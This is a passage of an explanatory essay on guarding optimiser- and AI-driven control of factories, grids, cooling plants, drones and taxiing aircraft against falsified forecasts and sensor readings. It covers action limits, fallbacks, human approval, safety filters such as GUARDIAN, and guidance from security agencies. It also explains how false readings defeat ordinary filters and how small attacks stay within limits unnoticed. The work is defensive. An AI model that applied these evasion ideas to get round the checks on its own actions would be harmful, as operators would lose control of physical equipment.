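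An operator could also decide what result would be good enough. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) studies a method that looks for the action that can withstand the largest attack while still meeting a chosen target. If the factory could accept a bill of up to €800, it would buy 6.7 MWh in the first hour and 3.3 in the second, which keeps the bill within that limit for any price error of up to about 45. This is also the robust plan for a set of that size, and Kurtz and van Parys show that a common form of satisficing usually leads to a robust plan for some set. But a manager may find it easier to name an acceptable bill than to guess the strength of an attack.

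The operator can also vary the hedge according to how much harm a shortage would do. If the operator ran the spare generator only in the 100 hours when that harm would be greatest, the cost would fall to €200,000 a year, and preventing two blackouts would cover it. An attacker who knew the rule could attack in a different hour, so the saving is worthwhile only if shortages in those other hours are less costly or easier to correct.

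## Bounding what the system may do

Even a robust optimiser's action depends on the forecast, so a sufficiently false forecast can make that action extreme. Operators can also limit the action directly, whatever the forecast.

If the two-hour factory ignored prices and bought 5 MWh in each hour, it would pay €500. Suppose its managers limit how far the optimiser can depart from this even plan. At the true prices of €40 and €60, moving 1 MWh from the second hour to the first saves €20, and moving it the other way costs €20.

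| Largest move from the even plan | Cost with a correct forecast | Cost with a reversed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | €500 | €500 |
| 1 MWh | €480 | €520 |
| 3 MWh (full freedom) | €440 | €560 |

Without the 1 MWh limit, the optimiser gains €60 if the forecast is correct and loses €60 if it is reversed. The limit cuts both the gain and the loss to €20, because it restricts the optimiser equally whether the forecast is right or wrong.

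The 1 MWh limit holds however false the forecast is. The robust plan for an error of up to 100 lost only €1 when the attacker changed the forecasts to €51 and €49. If the attacker could change them to €500 and €1, the same method would buy 8 MWh in the expensive hour and lose the full €60. With the 1 MWh limit, the loss would still be only €20.

Such a limit is hard to justify on average cost alone. If the forecast were reversed on 1% of days, the unrestricted plan would save an average of €58.80 a day and the limited plan €19.60. Tightening the limit lowers the average saving unless forecasts are reversed on more than half of days. Limits are easier to justify where harm grows faster than the benefit, for example where a pipe bursts above a certain pressure.

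### Fixed limits, rate limits and reserves

A fixed limit guarantees that the action stays within a known range, as long as the attacker can't change the limit or disable the device that enforces it. The operator gives up whatever better actions outside that range would have saved.

A rate limit caps how much the action can change from one step to the next, which gives people time to notice a mistake. Suppose a cooling plant can set its water temperature anywhere from 40°F to 52°F, but can change the setting by only half a degree every five minutes. False data would take two hours to push the setting across that range. Somebody who checked every half hour would catch the problem after a change of at most 3 degrees.

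Limiting what the system may do also slows its response to real events. A car that limited its braking to 4 m/s² would brake more gently for a predicted lane change that never happens. But it would also need about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h for a real obstacle, compared with 12 metres at 8 m/s².

Reserves can make up for an action based on false inputs, though they don't change the action itself. They guarantee enough supply if the shortfall is smaller than the reserve and the spare capacity can start in time and reach the customers who need it. The operator pays for that capacity whether or not anyone attacks.

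An attacker who lowers the forecast also lowers any reserve set as a percentage of it. Suppose true demand is 8,000 megawatts and false temperatures reduce the forecast by 1,200. A 3% reserve is then 204 megawatts instead of 240, and the grid is 996 megawatts short. The operator could fix the reserve in megawatts, or set a minimum for scheduled capacity based on metered demand at the same hour on recent days. An attacker who controls only the weather feed can't lower that minimum, though the minimum would make the operator schedule too much on the first cool day after a heatwave.

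### Fallback controllers and human approval

A fallback controller is a simpler system that takes over when something looks wrong. At best, it guarantees its own ordinary performance from the moment it takes over, provided that something triggers the switch and the fallback does not rely on the same false data. The company also has to maintain and test a second controller, and it loses the optimiser's savings while the fallback is running.

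If the fallback is manual operation, staff may not be able to keep it up for long. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, describes a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. In a 2023 survey by the training organisation SANS, 56% of organisations had a documented plan for reduced or manual operation and had practised it. The questions differ, so the figures don't show a decline, but they suggest that many organisations with a plan couldn't follow it for long.

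Human approval guarantees that no action takes effect until somebody agrees to it. The approver can reject a plan that looks strange, but a plan based on false data may look sensible to someone who sees the same data. A manager who saw forecasts of €51 and €49 would have no reason to reject a plan to buy more in the second hour.

Approval also takes time. A grid operator can review one day-ahead schedule each day, but a controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Reviewing each for one minute would take nearly five hours. In Google's data centres, staff at first reviewed and carried out an AI system's advice on cooling. According to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the operators said this took too much effort and supervision. Google and its AI company DeepMind then gave the system direct control.

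### When the limit relies on a false reading

Many limits depend on the system's current state. A drone can safely fly fast in the middle of its permitted area but not at the edge. A safety filter checks each proposed command against such a limit and replaces the command if necessary. One common rule is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − ρ) · h(current state)

where h is the distance to the boundary and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.1, the drone may use up at most a tenth of the remaining distance in each step.

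Suppose the boundary is 6 metres from the centre and the drone is at 5 metres. The filter should let it move at most 10 centimetres closer to the boundary. If a false sensor reading puts the drone at 2 metres, the filter calculates that 4 metres remain and permits a move of 40 centimetres. If the reading stays at 2 metres, the drone can cross the boundary on the third step, even though the filter approved every command.

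In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a real drone that was supposed to stay inside a square 6 metres wide. Even with an ordinary filter running, the drone left the square when they falsified one position reading by holding it constant, scaling it down or shifting it by 1.5 metres. It stayed inside when they added random noise to the reading instead.

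The improved filter assumes that at most one of the drone's eight measurements is false, without knowing which. It leaves out each measurement in turn and calculates which positions and speeds would fit the other seven, given the drone's recent commands. If the seven are inconsistent, it discards that combination. It then finds the commands that would be safe in every remaining case and chooses the one closest to the intended command. With this filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there despite the false readings.

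The test was fairly easy for the filter. The drone's second set of readings was an exact copy of the first, which the researchers then altered in software. Two real sets of sensors would disagree slightly even without an attack. The safety proof assumes that the filter can always find a command that is safe in every remaining case. When it couldn't, the researchers had the drone stop and hover, which an aeroplane can't do.

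### GUARDIAN

Tan and colleagues' filter protects against false readings from a few sensors. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) considers an attacker who slightly alters every input to a neural network that estimates the system's state, such as every pixel in a camera image.

Before operation, GUARDIAN calculates a safety value V for every state x. It begins with c(x), the margin to the safety constraint, such as the distance to the edge of a runway, and works backwards in time:

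V_k(x) = the smaller of c(x) and [the highest, over commands u, of the lowest V_(k+1)(next state) over disturbances d]

The calculation continues until V stops changing. If V(x) is then zero or more, the controller can keep the system safe starting from x, under any disturbance within the assumed limits. If V(x) is negative, disturbances within those limits could force the system to break the constraint.

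During operation, GUARDIAN repeats these steps:

1. It receives an image in which the attacker may have changed each pixel by at most ε.
2. It calculates the range of state estimates that the network could give for any image within that budget. The method is similar to the one for certified bounds on a forecast.
3. It widens the range by the estimator's largest normal error. The result, X, should contain the true state.
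4. It finds the worst case for the proposed command u, which is Φ(X, u), the lowest V(next state) for any state in X and any permitted disturbance.
5. If Φ is zero or more, it lets the command through. Otherwise, it substitutes the command with the highest Φ.

Rober and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second along a runway 20 metres wide. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from images of only 8 by 16 pixels. In the run they present, the attack made the aircraft leave the runway when it had no filter, but an aircraft using GUARDIAN from the same starting point stayed on. The calculations took about 0.03 seconds of each 0.1-second step.

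At one point, the range X extended beyond the edge of the runway, which meant the aircraft might already have left it. GUARDIAN commanded the sharpest permitted right turn. The researchers simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the altered images, and the aircraft stayed on the runway in all of them.

The safety theorem explains why this worked. It assumes that, near the boundary, the same direction of control helps in every state the system might be in. If all the aircraft's possible positions are near the left edge, turning right is the best response. But if X were wide enough to include positions near both edges, a right turn could send the aircraft off the right side. The theorem therefore requires X to be small enough. GUARDIAN can check this only during operation, because the network is easier to mislead in some places than in others.

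The proof also assumes that the system starts in a safe state, that the designers know the limits on disturbances and normal estimation errors, and that there is only one control input, such as steering. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes the pixels by more than ε.

Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with a filter that used the same kind of safety value but treated the state estimate as correct. A simulated vehicle located itself by measuring its distance from four landmarks, and an attacker falsified the measurements. The vehicle left its permitted area in some runs with the ordinary filter but in none with GUARDIAN. In another test, a filter that assumed the same maximum error everywhere stayed unnecessarily far from both boundaries, while GUARDIAN stayed well away only from the boundary where the measurements were easier to falsify.

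The main practical obstacle is calculating V, which usually requires a grid of possible states. With 100 values for each variable, the aircraft's three variables would need a million grid points. A drone has 12 variables, covering its position, velocity, orientation and rotation, and would need 10²⁴ points. Rober and colleagues plan to try learned approximations of V, which would be faster, but the guarantee would also depend on a bound on the approximation error.

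Some designs, such as the one in *Safe Data-Driven Predictive Control* (Vahidi-Moghaddam, Chen and colleagues, 2025), put the safety constraint inside the optimiser instead of in a separate filter. The optimiser can then plan ahead for the constraint, so nothing has to override its command. But the paper's guarantee covers only disturbances and modelling errors of limited size, and an attacker could cause larger errors. A fault in the optimiser's software could also disable the constraint, whereas a separate filter would still work.

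### Cooling systems under AI control

Google's data centres combine several of these protections. In the design Gamble and Gao describe, a cloud system receives readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the most efficient action that satisfies a list of safety constraints. It rejects actions in which it has low confidence. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a second list before carrying it out.

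If the AI breaks a constraint, control passes smoothly to conventional rules, and staff can take over at any time. Google also kept the AI within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. The improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12% when direct control began to about 30%.

The second check protects the data centre if somebody alters the commands on their way from the cloud. It might not catch a false temperature reading, because the same bad action would pass both checks if they relied on the same thermometer.

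DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane later tested a similar system on a university campus and in a commercial building. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report energy savings of about 9% and 13% over three months, compared with Trane's rules. The system had to respect 59 limits on its own settings and 24 on future sensor readings. It could guarantee the first group by never choosing a forbidden setting. For the second group, it relied on ten neural networks to predict the readings, and rejected an action unless

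average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

If the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F, the action passes when the standard deviation is 0.3 but fails when it is 0.7. This makes the system more cautious when the networks disagree. It may help less against an attack, because all ten networks learned from the same data, and a false input could skew their predictions in the same direction.

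One rate limit prevented the chillers, which cool the water, from switching on and off more than once every two hours. Before switching one off, the system therefore had to determine whether the others could provide enough cooling for two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the engineers wrote separate rules for that decision. If false data caused those rules to give the wrong decision, the limit could delay correcting it.

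The limits sometimes conflicted and left no permitted action, in which case control returned to Trane's rules. At other times, the limits prevented the AI from taking useful actions that were taken under Trane's rules. The engineers spent a lot of time working with Trane to relax the limits.

The AI also learned to compensate for miscalibrated thermometers. In one example, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The AI learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still get a reading of 45°F in the pipe. This saves energy safely if the chiller's thermometer is the inaccurate one. But an attacker who lowered the pipe reading by 2°F would create the same pattern. The AI retrained every day, so it could learn to supply water that was too warm while the pipe reading stayed within the limit.

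*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence from the two buildings as coming from live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists other real deployments, including a gas turbine controller and cooling for telecommunications sites. The results from Google and Trane show that bounded AI control can save energy in ordinary conditions, but neither account includes a test with deliberately false readings, so the results don't show how well the bounds resist an attack.

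### Official guidance

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published advice on using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The document, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), takes its short name here from the US cybersecurity agency that led the work with its Australian counterpart. The advice is voluntary and covers most of the protections above:

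- Operators should limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions.
- They should define safe operating ranges, and thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to staff.
- They should plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and include this in their procedures for emergencies.
- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

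CISA also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the equipment without it, which would weaken both human approval and manual fallback. The agencies' most relevant advice on false inputs is to train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving outside systems lasting access to the network. A cloud controller like Google's has to send commands back in, so a company that copied it would have to justify an exception.

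The guidance doesn't specify how wide the limits should be or how large an attack they should withstand. More detailed advice may come from NIST. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) sets out the agency's plan for guidance on AI in critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. According to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), NIST's guidance will recommend specific risk management practices for sectors such as energy, water and transport.

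### Harm within the limits

An attacker can do harm without breaking any limit. With the 1 MWh limit, a reversed forecast costs the factory €20 a day, which its managers might not notice. A year of this would cost €7,300, over 120 times the loss from one bad day without the limit.

The managers could also limit the total loss. Once the true prices are known, they could compare each day's bill with the cost of the even plan, and return to the even plan when the net loss reaches €100. An attack that began on the first day would trigger this rule after five days. But if earlier savings counted, an attacker who waited through a year of correct forecasts could continue for another year. If only the last 14 days counted, an attack that followed two weeks of correct forecasts could last ten days and cost €200.

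Small permitted actions can also add up across many devices. If 100,000 home batteries use the same false price forecast and each can change its output by 2 kilowatts, they can change the load on the grid by 200 megawatts at once. Limiting each battery separately doesn't prevent this, so their combined change in output needs a limit too.

An attacker may also want the safety system to intervene. Contradictory readings could make Tan and colleagues' drone hover until its battery ran low. In a cooling system, a single reading beyond its limit could switch control back to the old rules. If this happened once a day and staff took eight hours to restore the AI, the building would lose about a third of its savings. CISA also warns that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary shutdowns.

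Responding in stages could reduce this problem. When a reading looks wrong, the cooling system could first halve the range of settings available to the AI, then switch to the old rules only if the readings remained inconsistent. Each false alarm would be less disruptive, but the AI would stay in control for longer during a real attack.
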